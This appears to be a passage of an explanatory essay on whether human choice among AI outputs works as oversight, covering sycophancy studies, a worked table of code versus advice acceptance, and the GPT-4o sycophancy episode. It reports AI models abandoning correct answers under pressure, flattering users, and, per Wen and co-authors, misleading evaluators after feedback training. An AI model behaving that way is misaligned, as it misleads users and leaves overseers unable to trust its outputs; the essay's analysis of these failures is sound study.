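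Questioning an assistant is a useful check only if its answers are reliable. In Naveed and Fain's test, the model, when given no special instructions, ended up with the wrong answer about 40% of the time under pressure. A user who questions a correct proposal is worse off if the assistant backs down.

Writing an alternative first gives more protection. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. But people can still adopt an AI's answer after forming their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about 33% of the time.

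The evidence is mixed on whether people resist flattery more when the subject is serious. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred agreeable answers less for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (2.9 versus 12.5 points), but the preference in Chatbot Arena was stronger for high-stakes claims (16.3 versus 7.8 points).

The last row of the table may matter most. A reviewer with a blind spot misses whatever mistakes happen to fall in it, and if the reviewer's choices are also used to train the model, training rewards mistakes of that kind and makes them more common.

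### When a choice adds information

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI model writes 100 pieces of code and 100 answers to people who have argued with a friend. In each set, 70 are good and 30 are bad, but training on approval has made them all read well. The programmer runs the code against tests the model has never seen. All 70 good pieces pass, and so do 6 of the 30 bad ones. The advice has no such test, so people accept what sounds right to them. They accept 42 of the 70 good answers and 24 of the 30 bad ones, a higher share, because the bad ones flatter them.

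| | Good | Bad | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model proposes | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Code that passes the tests | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Advice that people accept | 42 | 24 | 64% |

The programmer's choice adds information because the tests measure something the model had not learned to satisfy. The people with quarrels would have done better accepting answers at random. They chose freely, but by the same standard that had shaped the answers, and that standard favoured the bad ones.

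Users can judge code more reliably than advice when they test it. A programmer who only reads the code and finds it convincing is in much the same position as someone seeking advice. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and co-authors in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on both coding and factual questions. Even good tests become less useful if the model trains on them, because the bad code that remains will be code that passes them. Advice can also be checked independently if the user asks the friend for their side of the story, or waits a month to see whether the friendship has recovered.

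### Careful experts and harder questions

Evidence from feeds may understate how well selection works when experts review the options. An engineer reviewing a change to a bank's software can run tests, ask a colleague for a second opinion, take all afternoon, and reject every option, whereas people choosing a video don't test it or ask a colleague about it first. Experts can also notice problems that ratings miss, as OpenAI's testers did to some extent with GPT-4o.

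In other ways, feeds may overstate how well selection works as oversight. People are the best judges of whether a video amused them, but a patient can like a treatment plan written by a chat assistant and be wrong about whether it will work. The assistant can also write the explanation that the patient uses to judge the plan. A feed can exploit a viewer's weaknesses only with existing videos, whereas an assistant can write something new for each person.

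Expert review also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about GPT-4o but had no measurements to support their concern, and the company relied instead on figures showing that users approved of the model.
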